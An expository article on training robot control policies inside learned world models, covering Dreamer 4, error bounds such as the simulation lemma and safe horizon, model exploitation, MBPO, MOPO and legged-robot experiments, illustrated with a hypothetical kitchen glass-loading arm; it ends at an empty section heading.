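# Agents trained in imagination and deployed on physical machines in factories, hospitals and kitchens

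## Training in imagination and running on a machine

Imagination training teaches a machine to act using two neural networks. One learns from recordings to predict what will follow each action, and the other, which chooses the actions, practises on those predictions instead of in the real world. Researchers developed the method mostly on video games. Roboticists have adopted it because trial and error on a physical robot is slow, expensive, hard to reset and potentially unsafe, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Model for Robot Learning*. Evidence about how such agents behave in factories, hospitals and kitchens is scattered. Few of the robots now working there learned mainly in imagination, so their records provide only indirect evidence.

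A hypothetical robot arm in a restaurant kitchen illustrates the method. The arm stands at the end of a counter, takes used glasses off a tray and sets them upside down in a dishwasher rack, one to a compartment. One camera points down at the counter and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. A kitchen worker brings the trays, removes the full racks and occasionally reaches in to straighten a glass.

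### The parts and the loop

The policy is the part of the robot's software that chooses the next movement. It takes the latest images and joint positions as input and outputs a motor command or a short sequence of commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that also take an instruction such as "load the glasses".

A world model predicts the next observation from the observations so far and an action. For the glass robot, the next observation is a camera image or a compressed version of one. Hou and colleagues count a network that generates plausible video as a world model only if its predictions capture how the future changes with the robot's actions. If the command moves the gripper left and the predicted gripper drifts right, the video is useless for training, however realistic it looks.

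Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined rollout, and the number of steps in the rollout is its horizon. Another learned network, the reward model, then scores the rollout. For example, it might give a score of 1 if the glass is standing in its compartment at the end and 0 otherwise.

Training joins these parts in a loop. A rollout begins from a real recorded image, perhaps a tray with six glasses on it. The policy picks a movement, the world model generates the image that should follow, the policy picks again from that image, and so on to the horizon. The reward model gives its score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Formally, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the expected sum of imagined rewards,

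J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The loop then repeats many times over. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a version for robots in which the world model predicts touch signals as well as images. The policy tries several behaviours from real starting observations, a frozen reward model scores how each turned out, and the differences between the scores drive the update. Only the policy changes.

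The training loop uses no real glass after the recordings end. The policy learns from wrong predictions by the world model or the reward model as readily as from correct ones. Small errors can also grow over a rollout, and a policy may score well because of them, a problem known as model exploitation.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of training in imagination to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the world and try out actions on them, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one system. Also in 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues,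 2026) recounts how David Ha and Schmidhuber revived this scheme with deep networks in 2018 and showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by its own model. The Dreamer series of agents followed from 2019. Its second version learned Atari games, its third handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration, and an offshoot, DayDreamer, applied the method to physical robots.

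### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) shows the whole procedure at scale. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond in Minecraft, a video game about digging and building in a world made of blocks. Starting with nothing, a player must cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third and then dig for the diamond. Experienced people need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier agents had managed it by playing the game during training, but Dreamer 4 had only a fixed set of recordings to learn from, 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors. The Google DeepMind team chose this restriction with robots in mind, because running a partly trained policy on a physical machine is often infeasible. Someone has to keep it safe, reset the scene and supply rewards as it goes.

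In the first phase, the world model learns from video and actions. One network compresses each frame into a small set of numbers, and a second learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the actions. The trained model generates about 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs. It needs few action labels. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still achieved 85% of the improvement that full labels brought on one measure of image accuracy. This matters for robotics because recordings of motor commands are much scarcer than video.

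The second phase adds two small output networks, called heads, to the same model. The policy head learns to copy what the human players did, given a task such as "mine iron ore". The reward head learns to predict when the task succeeds, using event labels in the recordings. Both heads receive the world model's internal state as input, but the world model does not receive the task, so its predictions depend directly on the actions and not on the goal. Without this restriction, the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when they are the goal, instead of learning which actions produce them.

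The third phase is reinforcement learning on generated rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, and the world model stays frozen while the policy improves. A value head, added in this phase, estimates the rewards that would come after the rollout stops. The discount is 0.997 per step, so at 20 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over half its full value. The update makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the value head predicted and less likely if it was worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human behaviour it copied in phase two.

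Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the actual game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It found diamonds in seven of them (0.7%). The same agent, tested before the third phase, found none. Success at making an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed, rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, while success at the easiest step, collecting a log, stayed at about 99%. Imagination training thus helped most where copying people had worked least well. The results are limited, however, because seven successes is a small number and the agent followed a fixed list of sub-tasks to decide what to attempt next.

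The paper describes its world model as "far from a full clone of the game". The model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, so a place out of view for longer may not look the same on return. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes frames that follow one another smoothly from an underlying world that stays consistent. Inventory errors break this consistency, and a viewer can easily miss them. Even so, a person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested.

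Robots are a small part of the Dreamer 4 work. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people then steered the imagined arm to pick up objects and flip a bowl. This tested the model's predictions, but no policy from the experiment ran on a physical machine. Dreamer 4 is therefore evidence that training in imagination works, but it provides little evidence about how agents would perform in kitchens.

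### Neighbouring methods

Physics simulators also let a policy practise without hardware, and press accounts often confuse them with world models. People write a physics simulator's equations of motion and contact by hand. For the glass robot, an engineer would enter the shape and mass of the glass, the stiffness of the rack and the friction of the gripper pads. The approach has a strong record with legged robots. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trained thousands of simulated walkers at once and transferred the result to hardware. A world model doesn't need those entries. Nvidia's DreamDojo learned first from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, and it turns motor commands into predicted images without hand-written dynamics, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. The drawback is that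 nobody can look up the friction coefficient in such a model and correct it. Some systems mix the two approaches. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs' account of its own product, describes simulations built from real robots and rooms.

Imitation is the usual starting point for VLAs, and it was phase two of Dreamer 4. A person guides the arm by remote control through a few hundred placements, and the policy learns to give high probability to the movement the person made in each situation. This uses no reward and needs no world model. Its weakness, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the demonstrations cover the situations the demonstrator got into, not those that arise from the policy's own errors. If the gripper arrives a centimetre off, the policy may receive an image unlike anything in the recordings, and its next movement may be worse. Imagination training can in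 principle supply practice from such positions, provided that the world model predicts them correctly. Some systems apply imitation to imagined data. DreamGen, which Gao and colleagues also discuss, uses a video model to generate new demonstrations and then trains a policy to copy them.

The word "imagination" is most confusing when applied to a third method, planning while the robot runs. Harvard University's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* reports on robots that use video to envision their actions just before carrying them out. Other planners generate several candidate movements, predict the outcome of each and execute the best. These systems need the world model while the robot is working. A policy trained in imagination can run without it, because the policy goes straight from image to movement without a search. Gao and colleagues point out that prediction errors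 therefore affect the two methods differently. A planner's faulty prediction affects its choice of the next action, but it can soon choose again using a new camera image. In imagination training, the error becomes part of the policy and stays there until somebody retrains it. One robot can use both methods, or all of those described here, so it is necessary to ask which method produced each part of a system's skill.

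### From a game to a kitchen

Minecraft is a program whose rules do not drift and whose designers decided what every block does. The policy only had to transfer from the world model to the game, and both are software. The glass robot has to transfer from software to a physical counter, where it will face several things that the game does not contain.

Contact is the most obvious difficulty. When a robot sets a glass in a rack, the brittle rim touches wire, and whether it breaks depends on force, which cameras do not record. The robot recordings that Hafner and colleagues used ran at five frames a second, which leaves enough time between images for a rim to strike a wire and chip. Timing is also a difficulty, because an imagined rollout advances only after the policy has produced its action, whereas Gao and colleagues observe that a real arm and the objects around it keep changing while the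 computer works.

Even a perfectly timed camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. Two glasses may look identical although one has a hairline crack, is wet, or weighs more because of a thick base. A small push or a trial lift can reveal some of these differences, but a crack may go undetected until the glass breaks. Gao and colleagues use a hypothetical cup-washing robot to show how hard it is to diagnose a failure afterwards. If the gripper closes without the cup in it, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and the missed grasp looks the same in each case.

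Failures on a physical machine can also cause damage. Dreamer 4 failed to obtain a diamond in 993 of 1,000 episodes, but those failures used only computer time. When a robot breaks a glass, the pieces are still in the rack when the next attempt begins, and the recordings probably contain few scenes like that. A success rate that sounds high in a laboratory can also mean frequent failures at a counter. If the robot places 99 of every 100 glasses correctly and the failures are independent, about 22% of 25-glass racks would contain at least one failure.

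People complicate the problem more than glass does. The worker who straightens a glass puts a hand in the arm's path. Nobody would stage collisions with a hand to collect training data, so the world model has little or no data from which to predict one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes more generally that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed body of training data. The reward model has a similar gap if it scores only whether the glass stands in its compartment, because nothing in training then teaches the policy to slow down near a hand.

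A kitchen robot's gripper pads slowly wear smooth and its joints loosen, and the kitchen may buy a different make of glass. A world model trained on recordings from the robot's first month still predicts how the robot and the glasses behaved then, and a policy trained inside that model is still suited to those conditions.

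## What theory says about acting on an imperfect model

Suppose each imagined step has a 1% chance of departing from what the real robot would have experienced, and a rollout never recovers once it has departed. After 100 steps, about 63% of rollouts will have departed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Researchers call this compounding error. In robotics, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the first error may concern an object's geometry, its velocity, the moment of contact or whether a hidden object still exists, and every later prediction takes that error as input.

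Sixty-three per cent is pessimistic. If the wires of a rack guide a slightly misplaced glass into its compartment, the imagined glass and the real one end up in the same place and the error disappears. The theory still starts from the pessimistic case because its guarantees are meant to hold even when nothing is known about the model except the size of its one-step error.

### The simulation lemma

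The simulation lemma converts a one-step error into a limit on how wrong an imagined score can be. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced its limit with the smallest one that holds in every case. The lemma follows a single policy in the real world and in the model, which share the same states and actions but differ in the probabilities of what comes next. It uses these quantities:

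- V is the policy's expected discounted score in reality, and V̂ is its expected discounted score in the model. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.
- γ is the discount, as before.
- h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still carry weight. It is also the highest possible score. It depends only on the discount, so it can differ from the number of steps in a rollout.
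- δ is the one-step error. For a given state and action, take the difference between the real and the predicted probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. δ is the largest result over all states and actions.

At δ = 0.01, then, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step. If the model's rewards are exact, the original lemma gives

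|V − V̂| ≤ δh(h − 1),

and the tight version gives

|V − V̂| ≤ h − h / (1 + δ(h − 1)).

If the reward model is also learned and is wrong by up to ε_R per step, the h in the numerator becomes (1 − ε_R)h and the limit rises. With exact rewards and δ = 0.01, the two limits, as shares of the highest possible score, grow as follows.

| Discount γ | Effective horizon h | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
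| 0.9 | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 332% | 77% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999% | 91% |

An error limit above 100% of the possible score carries no information. The original proof produces such limits because it adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the model and reality still have in common, of which at least a fraction 1 − δ remains after each step. The third row uses the discount from Dreamer 4, but the 1% error is assumed, not measured from that model.

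Lobel and Parr also give a version of the bound for undiscounted tasks of fixed length. For 100 steps at δ = 0.01, the score can be wrong by at most 37% of the maximum. That figure is lower than the 63% of rollouts that have gone wrong by the end, because a rollout that goes wrong at step 90 was correct until then.

Their worst-case example has two states, one where every step earns 1 forever and one where every step earns 0 forever. Reality and the model differ only in that one of them has a probability δ per step of moving from the first state to the second. A kitchen can come close to this. If a glass has a 1% chance per step of shattering and stopping the work, and the recordings contain no shattered glass, the model omits the kind of irreversible event that makes the limit tight.

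The lemma also limits how much worse a policy trained in the model can perform in reality than the best real policy. The model can underestimate the best policy's value by at most the lemma's error limit and overestimate the trained policy's value by at most the same amount, so the difference in their real values is at most twice that limit.

### When the model reverses a ranking

Errors in a world model's scores can mislead training only if they differ between policies. Suppose a robot can load glasses in two ways, and the restaurant counts +1 for each glass placed and −20 for each glass broken. The fast policy handles 100 glasses an hour and breaks 2% of them, while the slow policy handles 70 and breaks 0.1%. A world model trained on recordings without breakage predicts that every glass survives, so it scores the policies at 100 and 70 points an hour, and training selects the fast one.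 In reality, the fast policy averages 58 points an hour (98 placed, 2 broken) and the slow policy about 68.5 (69.93 placed, 0.07 broken).

The model predicts the right outcome for 98% of the fast policy's glasses and 99.9% of the slow policy's, but it overrates the fast policy by 42 points and the slow one by only 1.5. A little breakage in the recordings would not be enough to correct the ranking. If the model predicted breakage at a fixed fraction of the true rates, that fraction would have to exceed 74% for it to rank the slow policy first. The fast policy is actually better if the penalty for a broken glass is less than about 14.5 points. Recordings can easily lack breakage by chance, since 50 fast placements at a 2% breakage rate contain no broken glass about 36% of the time.

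*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes this kind of reversal as the definition of model exploitation. Write J(π) for the expected score of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its expected score in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the kitchen example, π is the slow policy and π′ is the fast one. The definition requires only that such a pair exists. Whether a training algorithm finds it is an empirical question, though the paper notes that controllers optimised in simulators routinely exploit differences between the simulator and real physics.

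Its main theorem concerns large sets of policies, meaning sets that contain some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it by a sufficiently small amount. If the scores of the policies in such a set vary both in the model and in reality, the model either orders every pair of policies exactly as they are ordered in reality or reverses at least one pair. It cannot turn some real differences into ties without also reversing a pair.

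The proof relies on the fact that a policy's score changes smoothly with its action probabilities, because the score is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. At any policy, one direction of change raises the real score fastest and one raises the imagined score fastest. If these directions differ, some small change improves the imagined score and worsens the real one, and the policies just before and after that change form an exploiting pair. For the glass robot, the change might be a slightly higher speed. If the two directions coincide everywhere, a longer argument shows that the real and imagined scores rank every pair of policies the same way.

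The theorem also applies if we consider only good policies, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best still contains slight alterations in every direction. The same is true of the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An imperfect model can still rank policies correctly in every comparison that matters to an engineer. In one of the paper's examples, mixing 30% uniform noise into the true probabilities did not change the order of a whole family of policies. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the reversal it predicts, so the two policies might differ by only a millionth of a point.

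Engineers often choose among a few finished policies, and the theory has no general answer for such finite sets. A comparison with reward hacking, in which a policy scores well because the reward function is faulty, shows why. Joar Skalse and colleagues argued in 2022 that for almost any finite set of policies, some reward function gives a different ranking from the true one without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the corresponding claim about world models is false. Its counterexample has three policies in a world of two states. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns the reward in only one. The order of the three is the same under every possible world model, so no model gives the different ranking that the claim requires.

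That counterexample rules out a general guarantee, even though no policy in it exploits the model. A restaurant with three candidate policies cannot tell from theory alone whether the model ranks them correctly, so somebody has to check the ranking directly.

### The safe horizon

Reversals between nearly equal policies rarely matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed notion with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable only if reality prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. The simulation lemma then yields a guarantee in a few lines. Adding the two preferences shows that the model's errors on π and π′ sum to more than 2ε. Each error is at most the tight limit from the lemma, so a reversal of this size is impossible if the limit is no larger than ε. Solving for the effective horizon at which the limit equals ε gives

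H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon h is no longer than H(ε, δ), which the paper calls the safe horizon, the model does not reverse the ranking of any two policies by more than ε. If the tolerance is one full step's reward (ε = 1), the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the one-step error. An error of 1% then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, or about half a second at Dreamer 4's 20 steps a second. An error of 0.01% allows 101 steps. Doubling the horizon therefore requires a model roughly four times as accurate.

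At Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997, the same tolerance would require a one-step error below about 1 in 110,000. Loosening the tolerance to a tenth of the maximum score would still require an error below about 1 in 3,000.

Heavy penalties for damage make the requirement even stricter. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the kitchen's rewards run from −20 to +1, a range 21 times as wide. Ruling out reversals of more than one point on the kitchen's scale therefore requires ε = 1/21, which at δ = 0.01 reduces the safe horizon from 11 steps to fewer than 3.

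The formula's limit is tight, meaning that some pair of worlds reaches it, but most pairs fall far below it. The paper compares the limit with the largest actual reversal in two three-state examples at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible score is 10. In one, the largest reversal was 4.35, and the guarantee ruled out only reversals above 8.52. In the other, the figures were 0.66 and 8.79. A robot may well operate safely far beyond its safe horizon, but the theorem does not show when.

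A more basic obstacle for physical robots is that the theorem assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the policy. The paper leaves continuous and partly hidden states to later work. Joint angles and contact forces vary continuously, and for continuous states δ can be large even when the model's error is tiny. If a glass moves to one exact position and the model predicts a position a hundredth of a millimetre away, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap, so δ equals 1. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, little more than a single step.

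One can measure error by distance instead, so that a near miss counts as a small error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that this requires the policy's expected score to change only gradually with the state, which is generally impossible to verify from a fixed set of recordings. The assumption is doubtful when objects touch, since a millimetre can determine whether a rim clears the wire or chips on it.

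The theorem is also hard to apply because δ is the largest error over all states and actions. For the glass robot, these include states with a worker's hand inside the rack, where nobody can measure the error because no such case was recorded. If a trained policy never enters the states where the model is worst, the theorem is also needlessly strict. Nobody can currently use it to certify a robot, but it gives reason to distrust long imagined rollouts and shows that a low average error is weak evidence that the model ranks policies correctly.

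### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually train a world model to predict well, and then judge it by how well a policy trained in it performs. These aims can diverge, a problem known as objective mismatch. An identity that Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work shows exactly where. If the rewards are the same in both worlds,

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + …],

where E averages over imagined rollouts. Gₜ measures the prediction error at step t in units of score: it is the expected real value of the next state according to the model, minus the expected real value of the state that would actually follow. A prediction error therefore distorts the score only so far as it changes what the policy can still earn.

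If the model draws the reflection on a glass wrongly, G is zero, however many pixels are affected. If it omits a hairline crack, G may be large even though the image is almost perfect. Ordinary training on images tends to reward accuracy on the reflection more than on the crack, because the reflection covers more pixels. An engineer could therefore halve the kitchen model's prediction error by improving its reflections and still have the fast and slow policies ranked wrongly. The engineer cannot simply train the model to make G small, because G depends on the real value of each state, which is unknown.

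*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites benchmarks in which visually realistic predictions did not translate into movements that a robot could execute. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports a related effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, yet policies trained on rollouts of that length did worse than those trained on much shorter ones. Longer rollouts also change which situations the policy practises in, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it does show that the model's accuracy over 200 steps did not justify training on rollouts that long.

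### Short rollouts

Janner and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which became one of the two classic remedies for an imperfect model. The robot first acts in the real environment and records what happens. An ensemble of networks learns from these records to predict the next state and reward. The policy then trains on imagined rollouts that start from randomly chosen recorded states and last only k steps. The algorithm picks a random network from the ensemble for each imagined step, so that the policy cannot adapt to the quirks of any single one. The cycle repeats with new real experience, which corrects the model in the states the new policy visits.

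Rollouts that start from recorded states can be shorter than the task. In a 1,000-step task, for example, a short rollout can still reach the end because some recorded states lie near it. As in Dreamer 4, a learned estimate accounts for the rewards that would come after the rollout stops.

The theorem behind MBPO limits how far the real score can fall below the score of the mixed scheme, in which the old policy acts in reality up to some point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the old and new policies, and let ε_m be the model's expected one-step error on the states that the new policy reaches. With rewards of at most 1, the guarantee simplifies to

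real score ≥ mixed score − 2(γᵏh²ε_π + khε_m).

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the rollouts get longer, because less depends on the old policy. The second grows as the model's error accumulates. It follows that taking one imagined step is better than taking none only if the model's error, ε_m, is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π.

In practice, one can measure the model's error only on the old policy's data. An earlier version of the theorem therefore replaces ε_m with that error plus twice the policy change, a sum that can never meet the condition. Taken literally, this version implies that the model should not be used at all, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge. They justify using it with experiments, in which the error grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data.

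Even the more favourable version of the guarantee gives little practical guidance. With γ = 0.99, a policy change of 0.1 and a model error of 0.01, the best rollout length is about 230 steps, and the guarantee allows a loss of about 660 points when the highest possible score is 100. The case for short rollouts rests on the experiments. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance a leading model-free method reached in 3 million. Scores in the model and in the environment were also highly correlated on Hopper, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model there. All these environments were physics simulators, so "real" experience was easy to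 collect and harmless.

Using MBPO on a robot means letting a partly trained policy keep acting in the real world, which Dreamer 4 was designed to avoid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the method and treats real data as essential, even where the updates use 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones. MBPO also takes more computing time. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as the same learning algorithm without a model, in addition to the many rollouts.

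A fixed schedule also sets the same rollout length for every situation, although a model may be reliable for 50 steps above an empty counter and for only 2 near the rack. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) restricts rollouts to regions where the model's estimated uncertainty is low. Changing the rollout length does not help when the model omits an event altogether, because a model that never predicts breakage is wrong at the first step in which a glass would break.

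### A penalty for uncertainty

MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, deals with the case in which the robot cannot collect any more data. It builds on MBPO but subtracts a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theory gives λ = γh. At γ = 0.99 this is 99, so an uncertainty of 1% cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step.

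The guarantee depends on one condition, that u never understates the model's true error. The penalised score of any policy is then no higher than its real score, so a policy that does well under the penalty must do at least as well in reality. Yu and colleagues also show that the policy π̂ that MOPO selects satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π,

where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts. The policy that produced the recordings should have a small U, because the model learned from the states it visited. MOPO should therefore do about as well as that policy or better, and it may leave the recorded behaviour behind wherever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

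The glass robot shows how the penalty works in the best case, where u equals the breakage rate that the model omits, 2% for the fast policy and 0.1% for the slow one. A broken glass scores 21 points less than a placed one, so a suitable penalty is 21u per glass. The penalised scores are then 100 × (1 − 0.42) = 58 for the fast policy and 70 × (1 − 0.021) ≈ 68.5 for the slow one. These match the real scores, so training now selects the slow policy.

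No one has such a u, so MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a range of outcomes, and uses the widest range as its estimate. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to tune. The inequality therefore applies to an idealised algorithm, and experiments have to show whether the practical version works.

Their experiments, again in physics simulators, mostly favour the penalty. MOPO outscored MBPO, which has no penalty, in 11 of 12 combinations of simulated robot and recorded data. In another test, the recordings showed a simulated two-legged runner moving forwards, and the agent had to learn to jump while running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt.

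Caution can also reduce performance. On one Hopper data set, half of it from an expert policy, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. MBPO scored 56.0, and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. Yu and colleagues also found MOPO weaker on recordings with little variety, and suggest that a model learned from such recordings generalises poorly. A robot company's demonstrations of one careful way to load a rack would probably have this lack of variety.

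MOPO's soft penalty lets a policy pass through a few uncertain states if they lead to enough reward. MOReL, a method from the same year, instead ends the imagined rollout once uncertainty crosses a threshold. Yu and colleagues see the softer rule as a potential advantage, because the policy can take a brief risk and then return to states where the model is more certain. The case for the stricter rule is stronger where one uncertain step may break a glass or hit a hand. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for physical robots.

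Both rules depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the networks' predictions are wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations if the estimates there are unreliable. The estimate can also be too low in familiar situations. If the recordings include 50 fast placements and every glass happened to survive, all the networks may predict survival with a narrow range of outcomes. The estimate u is then close to zero for the fast policy, and the penalised scores return to about 100 and 70.

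## Experiments on walking robots and plant control

A world model can represent a walking robot with a few dozen numbers, including the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt and speed of the body. The model doesn't have to generate images, and researchers can check its errors closely because they are measured in units such as degrees of knee angle. Walking on flat ground has little in common with loading a dishwasher, but mistakes in both can do permanent damage, whether the robot falls or breaks a glass.

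### Learning on the robot itself

*Learning Real-World Robot Policies by Dreaming* (2018) describes a camera-guided robot that learned to approach a target by training in imagination, inside a model built from a small number of random movements. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues applied the Dreamer algorithm to four robots, which learned entirely in the real world, without physics simulators or demonstrations.

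One process ran the current policy on the robot and recorded the resulting experience. At the same time, another trained the world model on that experience and improved the policy using imagined rollouts of 16 steps. For the quadruped, which received 20 commands a second, each rollout covered 0.8 seconds.

The quadruped, a Unitree A1 with 12 motors, began on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. People moved it when it reached the end of the training area. Soft actor-critic, a well-known algorithm without a world model, learned to roll over in the same time but did not learn to stand or walk. The published learning curve comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how often an hour is enough.

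After the hour of learning, the researchers began knocking the quadruped over with a pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones. The paper's two robot arms took about 8 and 10 hours to learn to move objects between bins, at 2.5 and 3.1 objects a minute respectively. The fourth robot, a small wheeled one, took two hours to learn to drive to a fixed spot. Only the quadruped worked without camera images.

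One robot arm stood near large windows and had trained after dark. At sunrise its performance collapsed, and it needed about five more hours of learning to recover. An agent that keeps learning can adapt to a change in its surroundings, but a business would have to tolerate poor work in the meantime.

The quadruped's falls were part of its training data, so its world model learned from the start to represent the robot lying on its back and to predict which movements led there. The robot could withstand the falls because it was small and wore a 3D-printed protective shell. Even so, Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning wear out hardware, which may then need repairs.

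### The Robotic World Model

ANYmal D is a much heavier quadruped, at about 57 kg. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained it without using the physical machine. Their world model, RWM, describes the robot with 45 numbers and predicts how they change after each set of 12 joint commands. The robot receives a new set 50 times a second.

The main novelty of RWM is its training method. The network reads 32 recorded steps and predicts the next 8 by feeding its own outputs back in, and training penalises the error at all 8. The usual method, teacher forcing, gives the network the true recorded state before every prediction. The network therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, although it must do so throughout an imagined rollout.

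The policy then trains on 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, per update. Hand-written formulas calculate the reward from the predicted motion and contacts, so the system needs no learned reward model. RWM also predicts when the robot's body will hit the ground, which ends the imagined episode.

On hardware, the resulting policy scored 0.90 for following velocity commands, the same as a policy trained directly in a physics simulator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Li and colleagues also ran a policy trained in RWM on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Neither robot needed further training after the transfer. In the same comparison, the Dreamer algorithm did not produce a policy fit to run on the robots.

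However, RWM learned entirely from simulated data. It was pretrained on 6 million steps from a physics simulator, then received further data from a single simulated robot during policy training. The policy was therefore trained in a neural copy of a hand-built simulator. The hardware result shows that the copy lost little, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for tasks for which nobody can write an adequate simulator, where a world model would be most useful.

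PPO used 250 million simulated steps, compared with 6 million for Li and colleagues' method. But policies already trained for similar tasks generated those 6 million steps, and the comparison leaves out their training. Li and colleagues concede that well-tuned training in an accurate simulator still gives better policies than their method.

They considered letting ANYmal D learn on hardware, as DayDreamer's quadruped had. In simulation, the partly trained policy exploited small errors in the world model and failed more than 20 times on average before training ended. Such failures correct the model in a simulator, but they could wreck a large physical robot, which would also need a way to return to its starting position each time.

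### Subtracting disagreement from the reward

The follow-up, RWM-U, trains its policy without new experience. Five output networks predict the next state, and the more they disagree, the lower the imagined reward, as in MOPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* reports that disagreement rose with prediction error over long rollouts. In simulated walking tests, methods without the penalty produced policies that fell or collided.

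Engineers still have to choose the size of the penalty. According to ETH Zurich's project page, when the penalty was too small, the physical robot walked unsteadily, collided with things or stopped walking altogether, even though its imagined rewards were high. When the penalty was too large, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. Engineers therefore cannot find the right value by looking at imagined rewards alone.

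The ETH Zurich team also collected about an hour of data, some 180,000 steps, on the physical ANYmal D. An existing policy walked the robot around inside a virtual boundary while a program picked random speeds and directions. An early version of the paper presents a policy trained only on physical data as proof that the method can work without a simulator. According to its appendix, however, these data were insufficient for fully stable learning, partly because they lacked the contact labels needed to calculate rewards. Simulated data with those labels made training more stable.

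A later version claims that models trained on a mixture of physical and simulated data produced better walking policies than a simulator alone. The project page repeats the claim but gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The hour of recordings contained no falls or collisions. The early version of the paper treats this as partly convenient, because the world model only has to be accurate for normal walking and the penalty discourages the policy from doing anything else. That argument works only if disagreement rises soon enough and far enough when the policy begins to depart from the recorded behaviour.

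### An independent audit

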